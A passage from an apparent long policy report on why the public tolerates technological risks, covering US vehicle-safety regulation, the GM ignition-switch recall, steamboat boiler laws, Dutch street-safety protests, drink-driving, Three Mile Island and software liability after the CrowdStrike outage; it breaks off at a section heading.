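The agency adapted to these rulings. It sent the engineer who ran its rulemaking office to a research facility in Ohio and replaced him with a specialist in cost-benefit analysis. It published an average of 49 final rule documents a year between 1967 and 1976, and 19 a year over the next decade. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–70 to more than 39 million in 1976–80.

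Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, disputes this account. He told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that the agency had continued to issue many rules, that recalls did not increase after its losses in court or its victories in recall cases, and that judges had not overturned an unusual share of its rules across all the litigation. Mashaw and Harfst reply that the later rules achieved little. About 98 per cent of the cost that federal standards added to a 2001 car came from standards already in force in 1974, or from later improvements to two of them. Their reply is persuasive about how weak the later rules were, but it doesn't prove that judges were the reason.

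Courts did not always favour weaker rules. When the Reagan administration tried to abandon the passive restraint rule, the Supreme Court stopped it in 1983, and NHTSA issued a major rule on airbags and automatic belts the following year. The legal explanation also cannot be fully separated from industry power, because the industry brought many of the lawsuits. Mashaw and Harfst themselves repeat a remark, attributed to an industry executive, that if the industry fights regulators over little things, "they never get to the big ones."

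### The car that would not start

The 1972 court decision left only the ignition interlock, which prevented a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Ford had promoted it as an alternative to airbags, and NHTSA had accepted it reluctantly. It appeared in 1974 models, and drivers hated it. Supporters estimated that interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year, but so many people complained that Congress banned the agency from requiring them or any seat belt buzzer that sounded for longer than eight seconds.

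In the same law, Congress made recall repairs free to owners, doubled the fines and gave the agency power to inspect factories, so the public outcry cannot have come from a general indifference to safety. As in Cincinnati fifty years earlier, people rejected a device that interfered with their own driving, but they were happy for the government to make manufacturers fix broken cars.

The timing doesn't support an explanation based on public tolerance either. The agency's defeats began in 1972, only six years after the Act, and no evidence shows that public concern had collapsed in between. People also still said they wanted rules when the agency was issuing hardly any important ones. In a national survey in late 1995, the U.S. Department of Transportation found that more than two-thirds of Americans thought the government should set standards for crash safety and safety equipment. It is easy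 to agree with such a statement, and few respondents probably knew how little the agency was doing. But their answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that the public was content to go without rules.

Tolerance may still help explain why recalls were so much more popular. Verasight's *Americans put most of the responsibility for traffic safety on drivers* (2024) reports a November 2024 survey in which 66 per cent said that drivers bore the most responsibility, and only 2 per cent said vehicle manufacturers. People who see crashes this way will be angry about a wheel that falls off, because no driver could have prevented it, but they have less reason to be angry about a car that protects its occupants badly after the driver makes a mistake. If so, the old habit of blaming drivers made recalls much easier to defend than design standards, though it did not prevent regulation.

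### Rules that followed the market

Mashaw and Harfst call the years from 1987 to 2002 an "Ice Age" of rulemaking. Courts were no longer the main obstacle, because the agency issued few rules that anyone would want to challenge. Presidents appointed administrators with little enthusiasm for the agency's mission, and the White House budget office demanded elaborate cost-benefit studies for rules but none for recalls. John Dingell, who chaired the House committee responsible for the agency, blocked attempts to revive it.

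Congress then ordered new rules, mostly after 2000, and NHTSA resumed rulemaking. But it mainly required what manufacturers were already doing. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, first appeared in passenger cars in 1998, and half of new cars had it by 2010. NHTSA phased in a requirement for it between 2009 and 2012. In 2007, parents whose children had been killed by reversing cars persuaded Congress to require a rule on rear visibility. By the time NHTSA issued the rule in 2014, a rear camera was standard or optional on 85 per cent of vehicles.

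A rule of this kind still has some value, because it puts the feature in the cheapest models and stops manufacturers from removing it later. Mashaw and Harfst suspect that buyers' expectations and the fear of lawsuits would have had much of the same effect. They also observe that at least some forms of safety now help sell cars, which Congress did not foresee when it passed the 1966 Act. The agency's crash-test ratings, published since 1978, give manufacturers a reason to compete on safety.

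In 2003 a federal appeals court departed from the usual pattern and struck down a NHTSA rule on tyre pressure warnings because it was too weak. NHTSA had wanted a standard that only the more accurate sensors could meet, but the budget office insisted on allowing a cheaper and less reliable system, and consumer advocates sued. Pressure from the budget office, rather than public indifference or hostile judges, had weakened the rule.

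Manufacturers recalled about 147 million vehicles between 2011 and 2015, nearly 100 million of them in 2014 and 2015. If every owner had responded, the direct cost between 2002 and 2015 would have averaged about $2.1 billion a year, at NHTSA's estimate of $100 per repair. Nobody knows whether the benefit was worth it. In a 2008 federal study of 5,471 crashes, investigators attributed only 130, or 2.4 per cent, to the condition of the vehicle, and some of those resulted from poor maintenance. But Mashaw and Harfst cite a statistical model in which recalling a particular car reduced its accidents by about ten per cent. Both findings can be true, because a recall may matter a lot to the owners of one dangerous model while barely changing the national death toll.

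### What a recall cannot fix

A recall requires a defect, and courts have defined defects narrowly. In the 1980s NHTSA sued GM over its X-cars, a family of compact models. The agency believed their rear wheels locked too early under braking and caused skids. It had many complaints from owners but could not identify a part that had failed. In 1988 a federal appeals court ruled for GM, noting that the X-cars were no more likely to have the problem than similar cars from other companies. If the agency thought all such cars needed better brakes, it would have to write a rule.

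Tedlow and Hundt conclude that NHTSA cannot recall even the riskiest model as long as its parts don't break. Under the same limit, most of the car interiors that doctors complained about in the 1950s could not have been recalled. A rigid steering column could kill the driver in a crash without malfunctioning, and every other car on the road had one too. The second collision was a problem of ordinary design, so recalls, which target exceptions, are badly suited to dealing with it.

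Recalls also depend on owners responding to them. Tedlow and Hundt report that about 75 per cent did so between 1966 and 1974 when the manufacturer paid, but that the average had dropped to 50 per cent by 1980. They suggest that the number of recalls may have reduced owners' interest, which would be a form of habituation, but offer no direct evidence. The rate had recovered to about 75 per cent by 2017, according to Mashaw and Harfst. At that rate, more than 12 million of the 49.8 million vehicles recalled in 2014 would remain unrepaired. A design standard avoids this problem because the buyer doesn't have to do anything.

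### The General Motors ignition switch

Even when a part is clearly faulty, someone has to decide whether the fault affects safety. GM took more than a decade to decide that a faulty ignition switch was a safety problem.

In 2002 a GM engineer approved an ignition switch that turned more easily than the company's specification allowed. GM put it in several small cars, including the Saturn Ion and the Chevrolet Cobalt. A heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could turn the key out of the "run" position, which shut off the engine and the power assistance for steering and brakes. Customers soon complained that their cars stalled while moving, and GM's engineers reproduced the fault.

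GM staff classed the stalling as a matter of customer convenience. They reasoned that the car remained controllable because a driver could still steer and brake, though with more effort. This mattered because a company has a legal duty to report and repair a safety defect, but can weigh an inconvenience against the cost of fixing it. In 2005 GM staff closed an inquiry into the stalling without making a change, partly because no solution offered an "acceptable business case". The company sent dealers a bulletin advising them to suggest that customers take heavy items off their key rings.

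The engineers had missed that turning the key out of "run" also disabled the airbags. If a car left the road, rough ground could jolt the key out of position, and the car could then hit a tree with no working airbag. A Wisconsin state trooper worked this out in a 2007 report on a Cobalt crash that had killed two teenagers, and he cited GM's bulletin. NHTSA also had his report, and that year its staff considered a formal investigation into airbags that failed to open in these cars but decided against it.

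In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch made the fault harder to find by authorising a stronger version without giving it a new part number. GM's investigators later noticed that the problem seemed to disappear in newer cars but could not explain why. In 2013 an engineer working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt took old and new switches apart and discovered the difference. GM began the recall in February 2014 and eventually extended it to about 2.6 million cars. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

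The early years of this case look much like the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA. GM departed from its own specification, found a reason to tolerate the result, and continued to tolerate it as complaints came in. The engineers knew about the stalling for years but did not see what it meant, because other people studied the airbags. But cost influenced decisions more openly than in Vaughan's account, and the later years look less innocent. Federal prosecutors charged GM with concealing the defect after some of its staff had understood it, and the company paid $900 million in 2015 to settle the case.

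The public had not grown used to this failure. Drivers complained about it from the start, but GM and NHTSA failed to act on what they knew. Once the facts came out, Congress held hearings under titles such as "Why Did It Take So Long?". The Transportation Department's inspector general made 17 recommendations for improving the agency's investigations, and Congress tripled the maximum fine for recall violations to $105 million. These changes again strengthened the recall system but did not address dangers that involve no defect.

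### People outside the car

The 1966 Act defines vehicle safety as protection of the public, not only of the people inside the car, so it covers pedestrians, who cannot choose the car that hits them or take it in for repair. Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* had described cyclists impaled on the tailfins of Cadillacs. One of the first federal standards accordingly prohibited wheel nuts and hubcaps that stuck out far enough to injure people.

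By 2022, NHTSA had issued only one standard aimed directly at protecting pedestrians in an impact, and it had repealed that standard in 1996 for having no effect, according to Saylor in *The Road to Transportation Justice*. Saylor also describes proposals that never became standards. Regulators proposed a ban on dangerous vehicle ornaments in 1967 but never finished it. In 1975, researchers working for NHTSA found that a vehicle's height and weight mattered most to the injuries it caused. The agency planned a rule on head injuries but set no date for it. In 1981, it proposed softer bumpers to protect pedestrians' legs and again postponed the rule on head injuries, which are deadlier.

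NHTSA dropped the bumper proposal in 1991, saying that the heavy sedans of the 1970s had given way to small, low cars that were less dangerous to pedestrians. It did not mention sport utility vehicles (SUVs) or pickup trucks, although Ford had started the SUV boom the year before with the Explorer. By 2020, light trucks made up nearly three-quarters of sales. NHTSA's researchers estimate that they are up to three times as likely as cars to kill a pedestrian they hit. Pedestrian deaths rose by more than 50 per cent in the decade to 2019, to over 6,500 a year. Saylor cites research that attributes part of the increase to light trucks.

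NHTSA estimates that technologies associated with its standards saved more than 600,000 occupants of cars and light trucks between 1960 and 2012, but fewer than 3,000 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists combined. People outside a car are harder to protect, since its belts and airbags don't help them, but that can hardly explain such a large difference, given that the agency never completed a rule on the front of the vehicle.

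Saylor argues that Mashaw and Harfst's theory doesn't explain this failure either. The court defeats of 1972 disrupted the agency's early plans for pedestrians, but the agency later issued rules on airbags, extra brake lights and even the switches for power windows, while the pedestrian rules stalled under administrations of both parties. Joan Claybrook, an ally of Nader who ran NHTSA under President Carter, later said that she had put airbags and side-impact protection first, and had written to the industry informally about hood ornaments. Saylor argues that officials and legislators came to see car safety as consumer protection, and so saw the buyer as the person to protect.

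Buyers have little reason to correct this themselves, because a tall, heavy vehicle that endangers other people may protect their own families. In 2016, SUVs were still 28 per cent more likely than cars to kill the occupants of a car they hit, and pickups were 158 per cent more likely. NHTSA had left that problem to a voluntary agreement among manufacturers, but it set a compulsory standard for rollovers, which mainly kill the SUV's own occupants.

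This gap fits the idea of motonormativity better than any other in American vehicle rules. The agency never finished writing a strong pedestrian rule, so nobody had to defeat one in court or in Congress. Still, the record shows whom officials chose to protect, not what the public would have accepted, and pedestrians had no organisation nearly as influential as the carmakers. The agency returned to the subject in 2024. It adopted a rule requiring new cars to brake automatically for pedestrians and proposed a standard to limit head injuries from the front of the vehicle, 46 years after it had first planned one.

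## What has made the public stop tolerating a technological risk?

In the months before Congress passed the 1966 Act, public attention changed a lot, while the death rate and the known remedies changed little. Three well-known theories address how governments come to act on a danger that people have long lived with.

### Downs, Kingdon and Birkland

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) argued that public attention to a problem rises and falls in a regular pattern that has little to do with how bad the problem is. He divided this "issue-attention cycle" into five stages. At first only experts and interest groups worry. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which expects a quick solution. In the third stage people learn that a solution would be expensive and would take away arrangements that benefit millions of them. Downs's example was car traffic, which causes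 smog and congestion but also gives people mobility. Interest then declines as people become discouraged, bored or unwilling to think about the problem. In the last stage the problem is still largely unsolved, but the agencies and programmes created while interest was high usually survive and do some good.

Downs expected this cycle mainly for problems that hurt a minority, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting in themselves. Road deaths meet at least the first two conditions.

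The political scientist John Kingdon put more weight on preparation. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines the three "streams" in his model. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something policymakers should deal with. In the policy stream, experts develop proposals, the best of which are technically sound and easy to carry out. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and changes in the public mood. A new law becomes likely when all three come together, so a disaster that strikes before anyone has a workable proposal should have little effect.

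The political scientist Thomas Birkland studies focusing events, which are sudden, visible harms that draw public and political attention to a problem. In *After Disaster*, he compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and concludes that their political effects differ. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 did highly visible damage, and the outrage Birkland describes ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spills. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* (2019), written with Kathryn Schwaeble, adds that focusing events also work differently at different times.

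These theories overlap but make different predictions. Downs's theory predicts that public interest will fade before the problem is solved, because people find the solution too expensive. Kingdon's model implies that similar disasters will produce a law only when a remedy and willing politicians are available. If Birkland is right, attention should jump immediately after a visible event, and the result should depend on what kind of harm people saw and who was ready to use the event.

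### Steamboat boilers

Steamboats were the first industry the United States government regulated for safety. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, cite an estimate of 3,270 deaths between 1816 and 1848, or about 100 a year. Most explosions happened at or near a dock. The crew kept the fire burning to save time, but the pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. As the water level fell, the fire overheated the exposed metal and weakened it.

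Steamboat boiler explosions drew the attention of Congress long before it passed a law. In 1824 the Aetna blew up in New York harbour and killed 13 people. The House of Representatives considered banning high-pressure engines, but it had little time left in the session and almost no information about boilers, and the proposal failed. In 1830 the Helen McGregor exploded near Memphis and killed about 60. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a society for the practical sciences in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. A bill to require inspections failed in 1832.

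Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes the Institute's experiments, which took almost seven years. The researchers slowly fed steam into a boiler in an abandoned quarry, and it exploded as violently as if the pressure had jumped suddenly, which many steamboat men believed was the only way a boiler could burst. Adding water to an overheated boiler lowered the pressure in the tests, although some engineers thought the water would flash into explosive steam. The Institute recommended inspections, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties for breaking the rules. Congress wasn't interested, and Daniel Webster reported hearing one member say that the government should "attend to its own business".

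In January 1838 the Senate passed a steamboat bill at President Van Buren's urging, but the House would not pass it. On 25 April all four boilers of the Moselle, the fastest boat on the western rivers, exploded near Cincinnati. Estimates of the dead range from 81, in White's *Blood and Steam* (2019), to more than 180. In June another steamer, the Pulaski, sank after a boiler burst. A contemporary quoted by Brockmann wrote that the nation must "shake off its apathy about steam navigation". Congress passed the first Steamboat Act in July.

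This order of events fits Kingdon's model well. The disasters of 1824 and 1830 came before anyone had a tested remedy, and by 1837 there was a remedy but no event to prompt legislation. Yet the Act left out most of what the Institute had recommended. It required inspections without defining a safe boiler. The boat's owner paid the inspector $5 for each inspection, and inspectors had no other pay for the work, so many inspections were careless or fraudulent. The Act also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners could not pay damages.

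The second Act, of August 1852, was much stricter. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and the working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Boats needed a locked safety valve that the crew could not tamper with, and engineers and pilots needed licences. The Act also required pumps, hoses and life preservers on passenger boats. The U.S. Congress passed it 33 days after a fire on the Henry Clay killed at least 70 people on the Hudson. Legislators could hardly have worked out such detailed rules in a month, so the fire probably sped up a law already in preparation.

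Langlois and colleagues' figures for the western rivers let us compare five-year periods around each Act. Multiplying their rates by the miles travelled gives the number of deaths.

| Period | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths from explosions per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1833–37, before the first Act | 2.3 | 87 |
| 1839–43, after the first Act | 1.0 | 63 |
| 1848–52, before the second Act | 0.8 | 180 |
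| 1853–57, after the second Act | 0.2 | 46 |

Langlois and colleagues found that the first Act had no significant effect once they allowed for the long-term improvement in boilers, although it looks fairly successful here. The second Act did have a significant effect, with the explosion rate over the next eight years averaging about 63 per cent less than the earlier trend predicted. Better water gauges and a pump that worked while the boat was stopped had also spread shortly before 1852, and may account for some of this. But the effect disappeared when the researchers moved the assumed date of the change to 1848 or 1850.

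The table also helps explain why people demanded rules while travel was getting safer. Between the mid-1830s and around 1850, the risk of death per mile roughly halved, but people travelled more than four times as far, so deaths doubled. Downs thought that conditions were usually at their worst before the public took an interest. For steamboats, this was true of the risk per mile but not of the number of deaths.

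The rules had causes besides the fear of sudden, random death, which White argues was their only source. White also argues that Americans had not changed their minds about regulation in general. But boat owners on the western rivers supported a new inspection system, partly because they wanted the government to pay for it, and the 1852 Act won votes from both parties. The fear later faded, and Kuenker (2016) finds in *In the Unlikely Event* that by the end of the century Americans had come to accept steam disasters as an unlikely but unavoidable part of travelling fast.

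### Dutch streets in the 1970s

In 1960 the Netherlands had 45 cars for every 1,000 people, about half Belgium's rate. By 1970 it had about 200. The new cars shared the streets with children at play and the many Dutch people who still cycled. *Mobility protests in the Netherlands of the 1970s* (Bruno, Dekker and Lemos, 2021) reports that road deaths of children under 14 rose from 278 in 1950 to 460 in 1970. Total road deaths peaked at 3,264 in 1972.

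Vic Langenhoff, a journalist at the national newspaper De Tijd, lost a child in a crash in 1971, and a second child was injured a few months later. He published an article headlined "Stop de Kindermoord" ("Stop the Child Murder"), and activists in Amsterdam took the phrase as their name. They occupied places where people had died, closed streets so children could play, and held bicycle demonstrations. Langenhoff had first asked for school buses, but more experienced campaigners persuaded him to target the source of the danger instead, as Streetsblog's *The Origins of Holland's 'Stop Murdering Children' Street Safety Movement* (2013) explains.

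Dutch officials were unusually willing to listen to parents. Maartje van Putten, who founded the Amsterdam group, told Bruno and colleagues that the transport ministry invited parents to help design draft legislation. When the group suggested a limit of 30 kilometres an hour in residential streets, the minister could adopt it without going to parliament, because the traffic code already allowed that limit during road repairs. Cities could also redesign their own streets. Delft had been experimenting since 1969 with the woonerf, a street where pedestrians and cars share the whole space, and plants, bends and narrow sections force drivers to go slowly. The national traffic code recognised the design in 1976, and by 1990 the Netherlands and Germany had more than 3,500 such streets.

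This case fits Kingdon's three streams. The campaign made the deaths a public problem, Delft had a working remedy before the campaign began, and a progressive coalition was in power. The 1973 oil crisis also made it easier to question the car.

The protesters do not deserve all the credit for the fall in deaths. *Ten years road safety in The Netherlands* (1978), a report by the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, estimated that 3,183 people would have died in 1974 if the earlier trend had continued, but 2,546 did. Many other Western countries had a similar drop, which suggests that the energy crisis and the new speed limits that came with it contributed. Deaths of car occupants fell most, by about 27 per cent, while deaths of cyclists fell by less than the average. A law against drink-driving took effect in November 1974. The causes SWOV examined explained only about half of the drop.

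In 1975, new seat belt rules probably mattered more than any change to the streets. SWOV assumed that belts cut a front-seat occupant's risk of death by 60 per cent, that 80 per cent of deaths in cars were in the front seats, and that belt use had risen from 15 to 45 per cent.

Reduction in car occupants' deaths: (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.15 × 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 16 per cent

The denominator accounts for the people seat belts were already saving in 1974. The result implies that nearly 200 more people would have died in cars in 1975 without the increase.

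The long-term record is better evidence for the new street designs. Road deaths fell to 1,285 in 1992 even though people travelled more, according to SWOV's *Towards a sustainable safe traffic system in the Netherlands* (1994). SWOV's *How has the number of road deaths developed since 1950?* reports 684 deaths in 2023, including only 20 children under 15. According to Streetsblog, the Dutch death rate was 20 per cent above the American one in 1975 and 60 per cent below it by 2008. Both countries adopted seat belts and better medical care over that period, so these alone are unlikely to explain why the Dutch improved more.

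Public pressure faded mostly because the solution was working, whereas Downs expected people to lose interest because solutions cost too much. Membership of the national Cyclists' Union fell from nearly 20,000 to 13,000 between 1979 and 1988. Several former activists told Bruno and colleagues that people had less to be angry about once cycling became safer.

### Drink-driving in the United States

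Americans had long known that drinking caused crashes, but penalties were often light. In 1982, the first year with comparable national figures, about 21,100 people died in crashes involving a driver whose blood alcohol level was at least 0.08 per cent. That was nearly half of all road deaths.

On 3 May 1980 a driver killed Cari Lightner, a 13-year-old who was walking to a church carnival in Fair Oaks, California. He had several earlier arrests for drink-driving and was out on bail for a hit-and-run crash days before. Her mother, Candy Lightner, founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), which soon had hundreds of chapters. Other bereaved parents had started similar groups, and their stories taught the public about individual victims behind a familiar statistic.

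Remedies already existed when the campaigners began. Norway had set a legal limit on drivers' blood alcohol in 1936, and Britain had introduced roadside breath tests in 1967. American states passed hundreds of new drink-driving laws in the early 1980s. In 1984 Congress decided to withhold some highway money from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and by 1988 every state had complied. Congress used the same method in 2000 to set a nationwide blood alcohol limit of 0.08 per cent.

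When SWOV assessed the 1974 Dutch drink-driving law, it found that drink-driving had dropped sharply at first, but it warned, based on similar laws elsewhere, not to expect much effect in the long run. The American decline lasted longer. By 2011, deaths in crashes involving a driver with a blood alcohol level over 0.08 per cent had fallen to about 9,900, while other road deaths had barely changed, from about 22,800 to about 22,600. Safer cars and heavier traffic affected both groups, so they can't explain the difference. New laws, stricter policing, changing attitudes and an ageing population all could, but we can't tell from these totals how much each contributed. Drink-driving deaths have since risen again, to about 12,400 in 2023.

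The campaign also benefited from the old habit of blaming drivers. Rules against drink-driving changed little for the sober majority and required nothing of car manufacturers. Blaming drivers had made the design of cars harder to regulate, but it may have made drink-driving easier to punish.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A control-room light went out when the system sent the valve a signal to close, so the operators thought the valve had closed. Other readings led them to believe that the reactor had too much water, and they cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted.

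The building around the reactor at Three Mile Island held in almost all of the radioactive material. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated that the two million people living nearby received an average dose of about one millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Most later studies found no clear effect on health, although some researchers dispute this. But for several days officials gave contradictory accounts of what might happen next, and about 140,000 people left the area. Nuclear power had scored highest on dread risk in the surveys, and the accident came close to the catastrophe people feared.

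A commission appointed by President Carter found that a similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier. Engineers had warned that operators might misread such an event, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. The commission also found that, after years without any injury to the public, the belief that nuclear plants were safe had become a conviction. Vaughan described much the same process at NASA.

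After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped issuing operating licences for about a year. It then required better training for operators, clearer control rooms and plans for evacuating the surrounding area, and it stationed more of its own inspectors at the plants. Power companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

Birkland writes that Three Mile Island had "less concrete results" than the Exxon Valdez, because its effects were intangible and politicians were already deeply divided over nuclear power. Birkland is concerned with politics and legislation, though, and most of the changes after the accident came from an agency that already had the powers it needed. An accident may have more effect when officials can respond without waiting for a divided legislature.

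It is hard to tell how much safer the rules made nuclear power. By 1979, American reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 500 years, with one large meltdown. They have since run for more than 4,000 years without another. If the old risk was one meltdown in 500 years of operation, this is a big improvement, because at least eight more would have been likely at that rate. But if the risk was one in 5,000 years and Three Mile Island was bad luck, having no more meltdowns would not be surprising even without new rules. The accident also doesn't fully explain the industry's decline, since power companies had almost stopped ordering reactors before it happened.

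### What the cases have in common

| | Steamboat boilers | Dutch streets | Drink-driving | Three Mile Island |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | About 87 a year on western rivers before the first Act, 180 before the second | 3,264 in 1972 | About 21,100 in 1982 | None measured |
| Identifiable victims | Passengers, including whole families | Children | Children and other bystanders | None, though a whole region felt threatened |
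| Organised campaigners | Engineers and officials | Parents, cyclists and planners | Bereaved parents | Anti-nuclear groups |
| Known remedy | Yes, but the first Act ignored most of it | Yes, already on trial in Delft | Yes, in use abroad | Partly |
| Culprit other than the victim | Owners and crews | Drivers and road planners | Drunk drivers | The operating company and the regulator |
| Who bore most of the cost of the rules | Boat owners and the government | Drivers, mainly in residential streets and city centres | People who drank and drove, and drinkers under 21 | Power companies and their customers |

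The number of deaths poorly predicts when people stop tolerating a risk. Deaths in these cases ranged from none to more than 21,000 a year, and most of the larger totals had been high for years before the public reacted. Identifiable victims helped turn the public against the risk in three cases, but at Three Mile Island, fear of what might have happened had the same effect.

All four cases had a culprit other than the victim and at least a partial remedy. That seems to support Kingdon, but these conditions do not guarantee a new rule. Cincinnati had both when its voters rejected speed governors, and the ignition interlock was a known remedy when Congress stopped NHTSA from requiring it.

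The last row of the table suggests a reason. Governors and interlocks interfered with every driver on every trip, while the successful rules put most of their direct burden on companies, on a minority whom other people condemned, or on drivers in streets where residents had agreed to the change. A public may stop tolerating a harm and still refuse to give up the convenience that causes it, so the most useful part of Downs's theory is his third stage, in which people find out what a solution would require of them.

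These cases also only partly support the idea that acceptance holds regulation back until a shock ends that acceptance. In several, officials had begun to act before the best-known event. The Senate passed its steamboat bill before the Moselle exploded, and Delft was redesigning streets before Langenhoff wrote his article. The public reaction then helped overcome resistance, as the GM scandal did in 1966.

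### Disasters that changed little

All four cases ended in new rules, which is why people remember them as turning points. A list of such cases can't show that disasters cause regulation. Suppose that 100 disasters happen and Congress passes a law after ten of them. Anyone who studies only those ten will find a disaster before every law. To learn whether disasters make laws more likely, a researcher also has to study the other 90 and the laws that passed without a preceding disaster.

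Steamboats provide many of the missing cases, in which deadly accidents did not promptly lead to major reform. Figures from Langlois and colleagues imply that about 135 explosions on the western rivers killed about 1,300 people between 1839 and 1851. Congress made only minor changes to the law in those years. In 1865, the Sultana exploded near Memphis and killed well over 1,000 people, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prisons. It was the deadliest maritime disaster in American history, but it happened in the same month that the Civil War ended and Abraham Lincoln was assassinated. Congress did not overhaul the inspection system until 1871.

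Some recent disasters have led to safety measures that were later largely repealed or never passed. A fertiliser depot in West, Texas, exploded in 2013 and killed 15 people. The federal government issued a stricter rule on chemical plants in January 2017, and the next administration repealed most of it in 2019. In 2023 a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Thousands of people had to leave their homes, a huge column of black smoke appeared on television, and senators from both parties introduced a rail safety bill. The harm was visible, the culprit was obvious and a proposal was ready, yet Congress ended its term in January 2025 without passing the bill. Large cyber incidents have also led to little new law.

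The accidents at Three Mile Island and East Palestine both forced people from their homes and caused no immediate deaths. The NRC could change the rules for nuclear plants under its existing powers, but the main proposals for railways had to pass both houses of Congress, and the rail industry opposed some of them. This fits the view that institutions and industry resistance matter at least as much as public alarm, though the comparison rests on only two accidents, more than forty years apart.

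### Do shocks produce bad rules?

Critics of regulation by disaster argue that legislators in a hurry often attack the wrong cause. Zeckhauser and Viscusi make a version of this argument when they complain that society overreacts to unfamiliar risks. The history of steamboats provides some evidence for it. After the Aetna exploded, the House considered banning high-pressure engines, but Langlois and colleagues cite a congressional report that found low-pressure boilers had caused more injuries until then. Even the successful Act of 1852 led to at least one dubious requirement. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (2008) describes how the Treasury introduced the Evans Patent Safety Guard, a controversial device that Bernhardt, the paper's author, treats as a failure of scientific technology.

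Rules made after a shock can also have effects that nobody intended. After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear plants had to have a workable evacuation plan. The local government around the Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York, decided that evacuation was impossible and refused to take part in one. The plant never went into commercial operation, though its owner had spent more than $5 billion on it. People who thought Long Island could not be evacuated safely believed the rule had worked. Others considered the outcome an enormous waste, caused by an accident with no measured deaths.

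The quality of a rule made after a disaster depends on the work done before it. In 1824 the House had no research on boilers and could think only of a ban. By 1852 it had the Franklin Institute's experiments and an 1849 government report, printed in 10,000 copies, that summarised them. The new law centred on a pressure test, which addressed the right danger. Langenhoff's first idea, school buses, would have protected some children on the way to school but left the streets as dangerous as before. Campaigners who had already studied the problem suggested something better.

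A poor rule can also be a step towards a good one. The Act of 1838 established that the federal government could inspect boilers, and its failures showed Congress what to change, though Congress took 14 years to pass a second law. This process depends on legislators returning to the subject, and Downs's theory suggests they may not, since the first law may reassure the public even if it is ineffective.

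## Why is defective software sold with so little liability, and is that changing?

Since 1966 American carmakers have had to meet federal safety standards before they can sell a car. Software makers have no comparable duty in the United States, and when a program fails, the user usually bears the loss. Licence terms, court rulings, buyers' ignorance and the habit of repairing products after sale all contribute to this.

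### How the cost of a defect reaches the user

The licence most people accept when they install a program typically offers the software "as is", excludes liability for indirect losses such as lost business, and limits any other claim to about what the customer paid. American courts generally enforce these terms, sometimes even when the maker knew about the fault. In 1993 the construction company Mortenson prepared a bid with a program from Timberline Software, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline had already found the bug and sent a corrected version to some other customers. The Supreme Court of Washington State ruled in 2000 that the licence barred Mortenson from recovering its loss.

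People who never signed a contract with the maker can sue for negligence, but under the economic loss rule, courts are reluctant to compensate someone who has lost only money. If a ship damages a bridge, the bridge's owner can claim for repairs, but shops that lose customers while the bridge is closed usually can't, because such claims would have no natural limit. Courts also expect businesses to divide financial risks by contract. Strict liability, which requires a maker to pay for harm from a defective product without proof of fault, also mainly covers injury and damaged property. Defective software mostly causes financial loss, so these rules protect its makers far more than they protect carmakers.

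Buyers could still punish careless companies by shopping elsewhere, if they could tell which products were secure. Suppose that spending $15 more on each copy of a program would save its buyer an expected $40 in losses. Informed buyers would pay the extra, but buyers who can't see the difference will choose the cheaper program, and the company that spent the $15 will lose sales. Some losses don't fall on the buyer. In 2016 attackers took over huge numbers of webcams and other devices that still had their factory passwords, and used them to knock major websites offline. The webcams' owners had little reason to notice or to pay for better ones.

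A software company can also sell a product with known weaknesses and fix them later with a patch. The company writes the patch once, but every customer has to spend staff time installing it. If that takes ten minutes per machine, an organisation with 6,000 machines spends 1,000 hours on it. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the weakness was, which increases the danger to anyone slow to install it. Hackers got into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 through a flaw for which a patch had been available for about two months, and Equifax got most of the blame for not installing it.

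### The CrowdStrike outage

Falcon, a security program made by the Texas company CrowdStrike, runs in the core of the Windows operating system to watch for attacks, so a fault in it can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small configuration files describing new methods of attack. On 19 July 2024, one of these files required Falcon to check 21 pieces of information, but the program had only 20. When Falcon tried to read the twenty-first, it accessed memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Many machines crashed again whenever they restarted, so staff had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the faulty file affected 8.5 million computers.

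The mismatch had existed for months, but earlier files had accepted any value for the twenty-first item, so Falcon never needed to read it. CrowdStrike later said it had released the July file partly because the earlier ones had worked. NASA's managers had similarly drawn comfort from each safe return of the shuttle, but NASA had seen the damage to its seals, whereas CrowdStrike apparently did not know that anything was wrong.

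CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but had sent it to all its customers at once. If it had first sent the file to one per cent of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, and waited, only about 85,000 would have crashed.

### Who has paid for the outage?

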